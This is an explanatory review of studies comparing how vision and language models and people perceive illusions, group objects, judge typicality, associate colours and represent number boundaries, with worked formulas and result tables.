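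The researchers started the model's reply with one of four openings and measured the probabilities of the digits at every layer. The table gives those at the last layer.

| Start of the reply | Probability of "1" | Probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|
| The line would hit the | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| The line would hit dot number | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| The topmost dot is the | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The number five is the | 0.03 | 0.86 |

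For the first three, the correct digit, "1", became the most probable around layers 35 to 45, with a peak probability of 0.40 to 0.50. Later layers replaced "1" with a spread of digits centred on 5 when the reply was about where the line would hit, but kept "1" when the reply was about the topmost dot. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the late layers override a correct answer when the model has to make a visual judgement.

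That conclusion holds only if "1" reflects where the line points. It could instead be a digit that the middle layers tend to favour. "1" also begins "10" and "11", and it appeared in the same layers when the reply was about the topmost dot, which requires no judgement about the line. The researchers could test this with a picture in which the line points to the fourth dot. If the middle layers then favoured "4", the case for an override would be much stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the logit lens works well in the last third of a network but often gives gibberish in early layers, whose numbers are not yet in the format that the final calculation requires. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer.

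A model's default answer can be mistaken for a correct one. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) applied the logit lens to three models' wrong answers about whether an object was present in a picture. In 68% to 91% of these errors, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer. But the right answer was "yes" in almost all of those cases. When it was "no", the middle layers favoured it less than 5% of the time. This is what one would expect if they favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed.

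Even if the middle layers do contain an answer, it may not influence the output. Researchers test for this by patching, which means copying a representation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes. Zhang found almost no changes, but his test could hardly have found any. The model had wrongly answered "yes" or "no", and he copied from pictures for which that same answer was correct.

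*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that models can detect what a picture shows and still report what is typical. The researchers gave ten models pictures such as a blue banana, which a model may call yellow. The models' representations distinguished the blue banana from a normal one about as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The researchers then copied representations from the normal picture into runs on the altered one. Copying only the last position in the text changed 0–1% of answers from the true colour to the expected one, while copying every position changed 60–84%. Nearly all of the effect came from the positions that hold the image. However, replacing all of a model's representations of an image is close to showing it a different picture, so the result doesn't identify the step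 at which the expected colour overrides the true one.

A similar change in later layers occurs when models count. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-3B 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. It counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In about half the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe on a middle layer had assigned the true number a probability above 50%. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number.

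These two studies make a late override in Qwen2.5-VL-32B more plausible. But bananas have a usual colour and ostriches have a usual number of legs, so the late layers have an obvious expectation to impose. It is less clear what expectation the late layers would impose on a line and 11 dots.

### Where the illusion answers could come from

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from human reports. People write the captions and labels from which these models learn, and they describe things as they see them. A model could pick up a general human tendency, such as judging lines to be flatter than they are, and apply it to a new figure. It would then inherit the bias through language rather than from the structure of an eye or a brain. This would explain why a model with accurate information about a line gives an inaccurate answer. However, captions rarely record such judgements.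 Someone who labels a photograph of a road will hardly ever write down where its edge would meet a distant fence.

Wang and Wang doubt that inherited human perception is the main cause of the errors they observed. They argue that human illusions depend on early visual mechanisms that a transformer doesn't obviously have, and that the models err in only one direction, by reporting illusions that are not there. The second argument works well for altered figures, where a stock answer is the simplest explanation. It doesn't apply to Sonnet's answers on the Müller-Lyer figure, which changed sides when the fins did.

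Those answers rule out recall of a fixed phrase, such as "the top line looks longer", but the models could still be recalling a rule. A model that has learned "the line with outward fins looks longer" only needs to see which line has those fins to follow every reversal. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the name of the illusion and its typical answer. Thinking also raised Haiku's average D from 0.55 to 0.77 on the same pictures, as it would if the model were working out the answer from a rule. But it also improved Haiku's detection of real differences in control images from 77% to 100%, so it may simply help the model compare things.

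The remaining possibility is that the picture distorts how these models represent length or brightness, much as it does for people. Networks that learned without captions show some illusions of brightness and colour, so a vision encoder could well show them too. Watanabe accepts that his data can't separate such an effect from learned descriptions of how the figures look to people.

The size of the effect would be more informative than its direction. People misjudge the Müller-Lyer lines more as the fins become more acute, while the rule about outward fins gives the same answer at every angle. An experimenter could lengthen the line that should look shorter until the model chose each line equally often, then repeat this at several angles. If the required difference in length grew as the fins became more acute, as it does in people, the rule alone would not explain the model's answers. Watanabe's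 drawing program lets researchers set the length and angle of the fins. To test the inherited-report explanation, they would have to train two copies of a model on the same pictures, one with human descriptions of length and direction and the other with measured values.

Both Watanabe studies are preprints from the same group, and the second tests its models' answers on a single picture. The evidence for recall is broader, since several independent groups found stock answers in models from different developers. For now, a vision-language model's answer that matches the human illusion is weak evidence of a shared perceptual bias unless the experimenter has also tested reversed and control versions of the figure.

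## How vision models group objects compared with people

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that when asked which of a fox, a starfish and a cat is least like the other two, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. Explanations of famous illusions are easy to find online, but answers to questions like this one are rarely written down.

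The odd-one-out task measures category structure without asking anyone to name a category, so researchers can use it even on a network that has never learned a label.

### From choices to similarities

Picking one object as the odd one out means treating the other two as the closest pair. The usual model of the task gives each pair of objects a similarity, s. The probability that someone treats objects i and j as the closest pair, when the third object is k, is

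P(i and j are closest) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

where exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, and 0.5 for either animal and a lorry. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.65, which add up to 10.69, so the probability for the cat and the dog is 7.39 / 10.69 = 0.69. Someone with these similarities would pick the lorry 69% of the time, and the cat or the dog about 15% of the time each.

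These similarities could come from a simple rule in which every pair starts at 0.5 and gains 1.5 if both objects are animals. Suppose a model instead adds the 1.5 when two objects share a colour, and the cat and the lorry are grey while the dog is brown. The cat and the lorry then have a similarity of 2, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out 69% of the time. If the dog were grey and the lorry red, the model would usually pick the lorry, as people do, but because of its colour. Agreement on one triplet is therefore weak evidence of which features a system uses.

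Researchers run this calculation backwards, from choices to similarities. If people pick the lorry 69% of the time and the cat 15% of the time, the similarity between the cat and the dog must exceed that between the dog and the lorry by ln(0.69 / 0.15), or about 1.5. Choices reveal only differences between similarities, because adding 1 to all three similarities multiplies every exponential by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

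When there are many objects, people can't judge every triplet. THINGS, a collection often used for this task, has 1,854 objects, which form just over a billion triplets. People have judged about 4.7 million of them, less than half a percent. To fill in the rest, researchers give each object a list of numbers. They calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results (the dot product). A program adjusts the lists until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The adjusted lists then predict choices for the triplets nobody has judged.

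### What people and networks weigh

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this method to people and to a network to compare the results directly. They used the 4.7 million THINGS choices as the human data. The network was VGG-16, which followed shape least often in the tests with hybrids such as the cat with elephant skin.

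VGG-16 can't answer an odd-one-out question, so the researchers inferred its choices from its representations. They gave it 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects and recorded the activations in the layer just before the one that produces the label. For each of 20 million triplets, they treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar and the remaining picture as the odd one out.

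They then fitted lists of numbers to both sets of choices, requiring that no number be negative and that most be close to zero. These constraints make each position in the list, called a dimension, more likely to stand for one property that some objects have and most lack, such as being round or being food. The fitting produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

Two raters looked at the photographs with high values on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They classified each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (what an object is or does, such as "food"), mixed, or unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The visual bias was smaller but still present in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

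The raters might have been biased, so Mahner and colleagues also tried to predict each dimension with a model trained only on text and given only the objects' names. Such a model should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. Its predictions largely agreed with the raters' classifications and showed a similar difference between people and networks.

To see which dimensions affected choices, the researchers removed each one from the formula in turn and measured how much the probabilities changed. Semantic dimensions most influenced human choices, while visual and mixed ones had more influence on VGG-16's. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions, as with the grey dog and the red lorry.

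The comparison may exaggerate the difference in how people and networks see. VGG-16's layer is used to name the object in a photograph, whereas people in the odd-one-out task have time to think about what they know. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may also rely mainly on visual properties when they first recognise an object. They ruled out the simpler explanation that people had attended only to the object while the network processed the whole picture. A new group told to judge whole images made choices that were statistically indistinguishable from those of a group told to judge the objects.

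### A dimension that only looks like "animal"

Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones closely, and several checks supported this. Mahner and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's value, and these parts fitted the dimension's label. They also used an image generator to create pictures with very high values on a dimension, and these pictures fitted the label too. Editing photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, mostly changed the expected dimensions.

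A photograph-by-photograph comparison of matching dimensions showed differences between people and VGG-16. Both had a dimension that looked like "animal". The human dimension gave animals consistently high values, while VGG-16's gave some animals very low values and gave high values to things that were not animals, including cages, mesh and natural objects. Photographs of animals often contain bars or vegetation, which may be why these things shared a dimension with animals. A VGG-16 dimension that looked like "string" also gave high values to objects that people don't see as string-like, perhaps because they are thin and curved.

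The earlier checks did not reveal this because they mainly examined what raised a dimension's value. The highest-scoring photographs on an "animal" dimension can nearly all show animals even if many other animals score low on it, so a label that seems to fit is weak evidence that a network has a human category. Across all the objects, the similarities derived from the two sets of dimensions correlated at 0.55, and the best-matching pairs of dimensions correlated at about 0.80.

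### Models that have learned from language

A second study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on 1,854 objects from language models and multimodal (vision-language) models. The judgements yielded 66 interpretable dimensions that resembled human ones. Xinhua (2025) reports that these dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and that the multimodal models matched human choices better.

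The two results don't contradict each other, because VGG-16 learned from photographs and category labels, while the models Du and colleagues studied learned from vast amounts of text. People write about cats and dogs together as pets and have little reason to mention a grey cat alongside a grey lorry. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that learning to predict text is enough to produce representations that predict human judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity.

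But training on language is only one of the differences between VGG-16 and the models Du and colleagues tested. A model that takes only text judges words rather than photographs, so a misleading background can't affect it. Du and colleagues' models also answered a question directly, whereas Mahner and colleagues computed VGG-16's choices from an internal layer. Either difference could make the choices look more human. An experimenter could separate the two by collecting one multimodal model's answers about a set of photographs and measuring the distances between the same photographs in its vision encoder.

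The resemblance to people also has limits. Having a similar number of dimensions in all three cases (66, 68 and 70) doesn't mean the dimensions are the same, as the "animal" example shows. The match with brain activity isn't conclusive either, since Mahner and colleagues chose VGG-16 partly because earlier work had found that its representations also correspond well to brain activity. A more demanding test is to look for objects on which matching dimensions disagree.

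Models that learn mainly from text have nearly the opposite weakness to VGG-16. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models came close to the human ratings on qualities such as emotion but did worse on what people see, touch or do with their bodies. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images.

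### Retraining vision models on human judgements

If a vision model groups objects differently from people because it weighs their properties differently, teaching it human similarity judgements should change how it groups them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a study led from Google DeepMind and published in *Nature* in 2025.

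1. They made a "teacher" that imitates people. They started with SigLIP-So400m, a model that had learned to match images with captions, and left its weights unchanged. On top of it they trained an adapter, which turns each representation x into Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of numbers. The adapter learned from the THINGS choices, including estimates of how divided people were. A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, so that the adapter did not scramble the finer similarities the model had already learned.
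2. They used the teacher to produce judgements in bulk. They sorted ImageNet's photographs into clusters according to the teacher's representations, then drew 10 million triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the three probabilities that the odd-one-out formula gives.
3. They retrained other vision models, the "students", to produce the same probabilities. Another penalty discouraged the students' weights from moving far from their original values.

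The student learns to reduce its mismatch with the teacher, which is the sum, over the three pairs, of p × ln(p / q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. For the grey cat, the brown dog and the grey lorry, the mismatch is about 0.81 if the teacher groups by animal and the student groups by colour. It falls to 0 when the student's three probabilities match the teacher's.

The adapter raised the teacher's agreement with human choices in THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, the best achievable score is about 66.7%. When the researchers skipped the second step and trained students directly on the human choices in THINGS, the students learned its small set of pictures too closely. In almost all cases they then became worse than the original models at learning ImageNet categories from a single example.

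### What changed in the categories

To test the students on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. The three pictures in a triplet came from three different categories, from one category, or two from one category and one from another. The table shows how often each system agreed with the majority. For people, it shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

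| Pictures in the triplet | People | Seven vision models before retraining | The same models after retraining | Gemini 2.5 Pro, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.3% |
| One category | 65.9% | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 61.3% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.9% |

ViT-L, a large transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, shows the original problem most clearly. It had learned to separate categories but had learned very little about which categories are similar. When two of the three pictures came from the same category, its choice matched the majority's 93.7% of the time. When all three came from different categories, it matched 35.5% of the time, barely more often than guessing would.

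After retraining, the models scored higher than people did on two kinds of triplet. The higher scores don't mean that the models group objects in a more human way than people do. If 60% of people choose the same answer on each triplet, one person agrees with the majority about 60% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most common answer agrees 100% of the time.

On triplets from three categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model, agreed with the majority about as often as one person does. This fits the results of Du and colleagues, but the same complication applies. Gemini answered a question in words, while the other models' scores come from distances between representations.

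The retraining also reorganised the students' representations. In ViT-B, a smaller relative of ViT-L, pictures of lizards had been close to pictures of some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background, but after retraining they were close to pictures of other animals. In general, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together, pictures of different animals moved somewhat closer, and pictures of animals and vehicles moved apart. Models that had started with quite different arrangements ended up with similar ones.

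The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. For triplets from three categories, the original models' uncertainty had almost no correlation with how long people took to decide. Retraining raised the correlation to between about 0.4 and 0.5, so the models tended to be less certain about triplets that people took longer to decide.

### Effects on robustness, and what stayed different

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether retraining made the models' representations more useful. They gave four models one labelled example per category from each of ten sets of pictures, and retraining improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and picture set. It also helped every model recognise members of a category that differed from the examples it had seen, such as poodles after Dalmatians. On a set of photographs that tend to mislead models but not people, accuracy rose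 by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Much of the benefit came from copying a strong model, although Lampinen and Greff present these gains as a benefit of making models more human-like. In a control experiment, they repeated the second and third steps with the teacher's original representations, without the adapter, so that no human judgements were involved. Most of the improvement in learning from one example remained, and human judgements added a small but fairly consistent further gain. Human judgements may have mattered more for recognising unfamiliar members of a category, because some students did better at this than the teacher. Results were mixed on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings, where SigLIP-type models became slightly worse.

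The control did confirm that human judgements changed what the representations mean. The researchers compared two retrained ViT-B models, one trained with human judgements and one without them, and picked the pairs of pictures on which the models disagreed most. They then asked 49 other people how similar the pictures in each pair were in content. These ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the first model's similarities. Their correlation with the second model's was −0.12, too weak to distinguish from no relation.

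On triplets drawn from a single category, all the students stayed below the human level, and one, DINOv1, did not improve at all. Retraining also made no clear difference to how well the models matched human ratings of similarity among fruits, among vegetables or among pieces of furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this may be because THINGS contains fewer of these items than animals and vehicles. The models' judgements about small distorted image patches, which depend on fine visual detail rather than meaning, also barely changed.

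The method also gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, whereas people's judgements depend on context. Someone sorting pictures by colour, for example, might group a white cat with a white lorry rather than with a black dog. Judgements may also vary between individuals and cultures. The researchers acknowledge both limits and add that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, since human judgements contain errors and contradictions.

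### Why the original groupings differed

Several of the students use the same ViT-B transformer architecture and differ only in their training. The table compares their agreement with people on triplets from three categories. "Adapter only" means that the researchers fitted an adapter to a model's representations, as they had for the teacher, and left the model itself unchanged.

| What the model learned from | Original | Adapter only | Retrained without human judgements | Retrained with human judgements |
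|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels (ViT-B) | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet pictures without labels (DINOv1) | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| A larger set of pictures without labels (DINOv2) | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| Writing captions (CapPa) | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| Matching pictures with captions (SigLIP) | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

An adapter can only compute weighted sums of the numbers already in a representation. It raised SigLIP's score from 46.9% to 68.2%, almost as much as full retraining did. SigLIP's representations must therefore have contained the distinctions people use, but these had too little influence on the similarities computed from them. The adapter helped the model trained on category labels much less, so most of the relevant structure was either missing from that model's representations or in a form that weighted sums could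 not extract.

The training objective is a likely reason. A network that learns to name ImageNet's categories gets the same penalty for calling a poodle a lorry as for calling it a terrier, provided it gives the correct answer the same probability in both cases. It must learn to tell poodles from both, but the objective doesn't directly reward it for placing poodles nearer to terriers than to lorries. This is consistent with *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), which found that training data and objective affect agreement with people much more than architecture does.

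Language can't fully explain the more human-like groupings. DINOv2 learned without captions, yet its original representations agreed with people more often than those of either caption-trained model, and the adapter brought it close to them. A large enough set of pictures seems to contain much of what a model needs to group objects as people do. Captions may make this structure easier to extract, but they don't by themselves lead a model to weight it as people do.

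Training on ecoset's everyday categories did not reliably improve agreement with people either. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared four older networks trained on ImageNet with versions trained on ecoset. The ecoset versions agreed with people more often in only 6 of 12 comparisons, and none agreed with people on more than 46% of triplets drawn from three categories. The comparison somewhat favours the ImageNet versions, because the pictures in Levels come from ImageNet.

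The same transformers reached human levels of agreement after retraining, so their architecture had not prevented them from grouping distant categories as people do. But the retrained models learned their new weighting from human answers, so their success doesn't explain how people acquire it. People may group a lizard with a dog because both move by themselves and need food, traits that a still photograph shows poorly. Training a network to predict what objects do, without captions or human judgements, would test that explanation.

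## Category structure in language models

Language models learn from text, in which people have already sorted things into groups. A model trained on enough sentences about birds can learn which animals are birds without seeing any of them. But the word "bird" covers thousands of species, so it leaves out differences such as those between a robin and a penguin. One theory treats human categories as a compromise between short messages and detailed ones, and researchers can use it to compare the categories of people and machines.

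### A short code or a detailed one

Suppose a fruit turns from green to red as it ripens, passing through six shades that are equally common at the market. The chance that a fruit is ripe is 0 for the greenest shade, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1. A seller describes the colour over the telephone to a buyer who cares only about ripeness. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000, scores the seller's vocabulary by

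score = I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

where X is the shade, Z is the word and Y is whether the fruit is ripe. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that disappear when someone learns the other. The first term is the complexity of the code, or how much the choice of word depends on the shade. The second is its accuracy, or how much the word tells the buyer about ripeness. β sets how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth, and lower scores are better.

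With two words, the seller calls the three greener shades "green" and the other three "red". Each word is equally likely, so the complexity is 1 bit. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact with probability p is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Before the call, the fruit has a 0.5 chance of being ripe, and H(0.5) is 1 bit. The word "green" lowers the chance to (0 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.2, and H(0.2) is 0.72 bits. The word "red" raises it to 0.8, which leaves the same uncertainty. The accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

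With three words, each covering two neighbouring shades, the complexity rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The chances of ripeness become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which leave an average of 0.65 bits of uncertainty, so the accuracy is 0.35 bits. The table also includes a vocabulary with a word for every shade.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Score if β = 5 | Score if β = 10 | Score if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
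| Two words | 1.00 | 0.28 | −0.39 | −1.78 | −4.56 |
| Three words | 1.58 | 0.35 | −0.19 | −1.96 | −5.50 |
| Six words | 2.58 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −1.77 | −6.13 |

Three words beat two only if β is above about 7.7. The best vocabulary also depends on Y, because a buyer who wanted fruit to match a tablecloth would need different words. So calling a set of categories efficient means little without saying what the categories are for.

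Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Tishby applied this method to colour names in 2018. According to *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), the method explains much of the variation in colour naming between languages. It also explains why blurred boundaries, where speakers name the same colour inconsistently, can be efficient. The 2019 study found that Dutch and French names for containers are also close to the best possible trade-off.

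### Model clusters and human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used a related measure in *From Tokens to Thoughts* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that human categories are less efficient than those of language models. Their human data came from three classic studies from the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together, the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, an orange is a typical fruit, but a squash is not.

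The researchers extracted representations of the items from more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion weights. They grouped the representations using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. They then compared the clusters with the human categories using a version of mutual information where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means a perfect match.

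Every model beat chance. Agreement averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60 with only 340 million weights. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate transformers and give each word one fixed list of numbers, did about as well as many recent models. The broad groups therefore seem easy to learn from which words appear near each other. In OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

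The models did much worse on typicality. If a model treats a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, its representation of "robin" should be closer to its representation of "bird" than its representation of "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues ranked the members of each category by this closeness and compared the ranking with the human ranking. Most correlations were below 0.2, and BERT's was 0.38. The layers that separated categories best generally matched human typicality less well than the input layer did. Translating the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian gave similarly weak results.

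For the claim about efficiency, they scored each set of clusters by

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

where X is the item, C is its cluster, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its cluster. Model clusters had lower, and therefore better, scores than human categories however many clusters the researchers asked for. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that is useful for flexible reasoning.

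This comparison favours the models, because k-means is designed to minimise distortion. Suppose a model places a robin at 0, a penguin at 6, a salmon at 7 and a tuna at 8 on a single scale. Sorting them into birds and fish gives a distortion of 4.6. K-means groups the penguin with the fish, which lowers the distortion to 0.5. With β = 1, L falls from 5.6 to 1.3, even though the new groups are less useful for telling which animals have feathers.

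The score contains no Y, so it measures how well categories fit a model's representations rather than how well they serve a purpose. Human categories can score poorly and still be close to optimal for communication, as the container names were. A fairer test would also score the human categories using distances inferred from human judgements, such as odd-one-out choices. The poor match on typicality doesn't depend on this score and is better evidence of a real difference.

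*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) extends the tests of categories and typicality to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a small set of active features out of many possible ones. It reuses the same human ratings, so it is not an independent replication.

### Asking instead of measuring

The distance between "robin" and "bird" measures typicality only indirectly. A model might encode that robins are typical birds in some other way, so researchers have also questioned models directly.

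*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studies statements such as "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although male ducks lay none. Twelve models rated how characteristic various properties are of a category. All twelve gave higher ratings to properties that things have because of the kind of thing they are. Nine ranked seven types of statement in line with human ratings. Seven of the twelve also distinguished how characteristic a property is from how common it is. They rated laying eggs, for ducks, and similar properties as more characteristic than properties like having a radio, for cars, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for each model's estimates of how common the properties were.

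Agreement was lower on which events are typical. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested 28 combinations of model and prompting method. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be because people rarely write down events they take for granted, whereas textbooks and encyclopedias do mention facts such as that ducks lay eggs.

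People also use categories to draw conclusions about new members. They are most confident that a new bear has an unfamiliar property when told that "all bears" have it, less confident when told that "bears" have it, and least confident when told that "some bears" have it. Children show the same order from about age four. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with vision-language models. They first checked whether ten models could identify the animals and understood "all" and "some". Two passed both checks reliably, and both followed the human order.

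Models seem less able to adjust what they know about a category to the context. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) measured how strongly models favour a word such as "fast" after "airplanes are", and after versions of the phrase with added context that should strengthen or weaken the expectation. For example, adding "with strong engines" should make "fast" a better continuation. The smallest model, with 14 million weights, passed this kind of test 82% of the time, but the largest passed about half the time, which is chance. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the bare statement more strongly. However, a person might also finish "airplanes with strong engines are" with "expensive", so a lower score for "fast" doesn't prove that the model failed to take the context into account.

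A small model was trained on stories about invented categories, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. Repeating the same plain statement made the model less flexible, while a mixture of examples, exceptions and explanations helped. What a model learns about a category therefore depends on how the text expresses it as well as how often the text mentions it.

The basic level of categorisation is the level of "chair" rather than "furniture". *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pedrotti and colleagues, which found that models do well at inferring basic-level categories but often struggle with broader ones, as Rosch's account would suggest. This result doesn't show whether models prefer basic-level names as people do, because inferring a category is a different task from choosing a name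 for an object.

### Colour without sight

Colour is a useful test case because shades vary continuously, languages divide them differently, and a model trained only on text receives no visual input. Researchers can still ask such a model to name a colour by giving it a hex code, the six characters that specify a colour on a web page. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted the same codes into different categories in Russian and English. The language of the question might change how the model represents the colour, or only which word it selects.

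Networks can also arrive at human-like colour names without copying them from text. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had neural networks learn colour names from one another and use them to communicate. The names became efficient by the information-bottleneck measure and resembled those of human languages. Neither learning alone nor communication alone produced this result as clearly. The pressure to be understood may therefore be one source of human colour categories, and machines can be subject to it too. A language model learns the results of that process from text without going through it. An experimenter could test the efficiency of a model's colour naming by having it name a full set of colour samples and calculating the complexity and accuracy of its vocabulary.

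In *Statistical or embodied?*, published in *Cognitive Science*, Douglas Guilbeault of Stanford University and his colleagues tested what text-only training misses about colour. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose which of a dozen colours best and least matched various terms. GPT-3.5 answered each question more than 100 times. Some terms, such as "grass", had an obvious colour, but most did not, including "shame", "sociology", the numbers one to five and made-up words like "gricker".

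When people matched terms to colours, about 20% to 40% chose the same colour for any given term, compared with 8% by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed from theirs. It associated maths with blue, as people did, but "gricker" with green, while people most often chose grey. It did worse when asked for opposites. For the opposite of maths, people most often chose pink and the model most often chose purple. It also often failed to explain new colour metaphors coherently. Professional painters were the group most likely to explain the metaphors through experience of colour.

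Colour-blind men's answers were closer to those of men with normal vision than to GPT-3.5's. In *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), an AIhub interview about the study, Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on the statistics of language, their answers would have resembled the model's. He thinks they draw on other bodily experience, including emotions, sounds and the shades they can see.

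Men with reduced colour vision gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the model's lack of full colour vision is less likely to explain its answers. The two groups of men also share a culture and hear words as sounds, and either could explain why they agree. With made-up words, spelling may matter too, since "gricker" begins like both "grey" and "green". A comparison with people blind from birth would better test whether seeing colour matters.

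GPT-3.5 is also an old model. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strongly 71 colours go with various concepts, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) found that newer models were closer to Japanese participants than older ones, but still weak on words for emotions and impressions, such as "old-fashioned". GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so the improvement doesn't show that models can learn these associations from text alone. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* suggests that text does carry a surprising amount of information about how things look. It also cites evidence from brain recordings that people blind from birth have knowledge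 of colour derived from language.

### The gap between 9 and 10

Text also contains boundaries that have little to do with the things it describes. Ten apples are only one more than nine, but "10" has twice as many digits as "9". In a March 2026 study, Cacioli tested whether this change in notation affects how language models represent numbers.

He placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and averaged each model's representations over four sentences. For every pair of numbers, he measured the distance between representations at each layer. He then compared these distances with two predictions. The first treats numbers as a smooth scale on which ratios matter, so that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 5 and 10:

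distance = |ln x − ln y|

The second prediction adds 1 to the first when one number has more digits than the other. For 4 and 9, both predictions give 0.81. For 9 and 10, the first gives 0.11 and the second gives 1.11, so the second puts 9 nearer to 4 than to 10.

The second prediction fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The table shows how much it raised the correlation with the measured distances, averaged over those layers. "Hot and cold" refers to temperatures, with an assumed boundary at about 22 °C. The last column covers made-up words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", that the models were told to treat as an ordered series.

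| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Control at 150 | Hot and cold | Ordered made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | −0.062 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | −0.069 | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | −0.038 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | −0.027 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | −0.009 | 0.017 |
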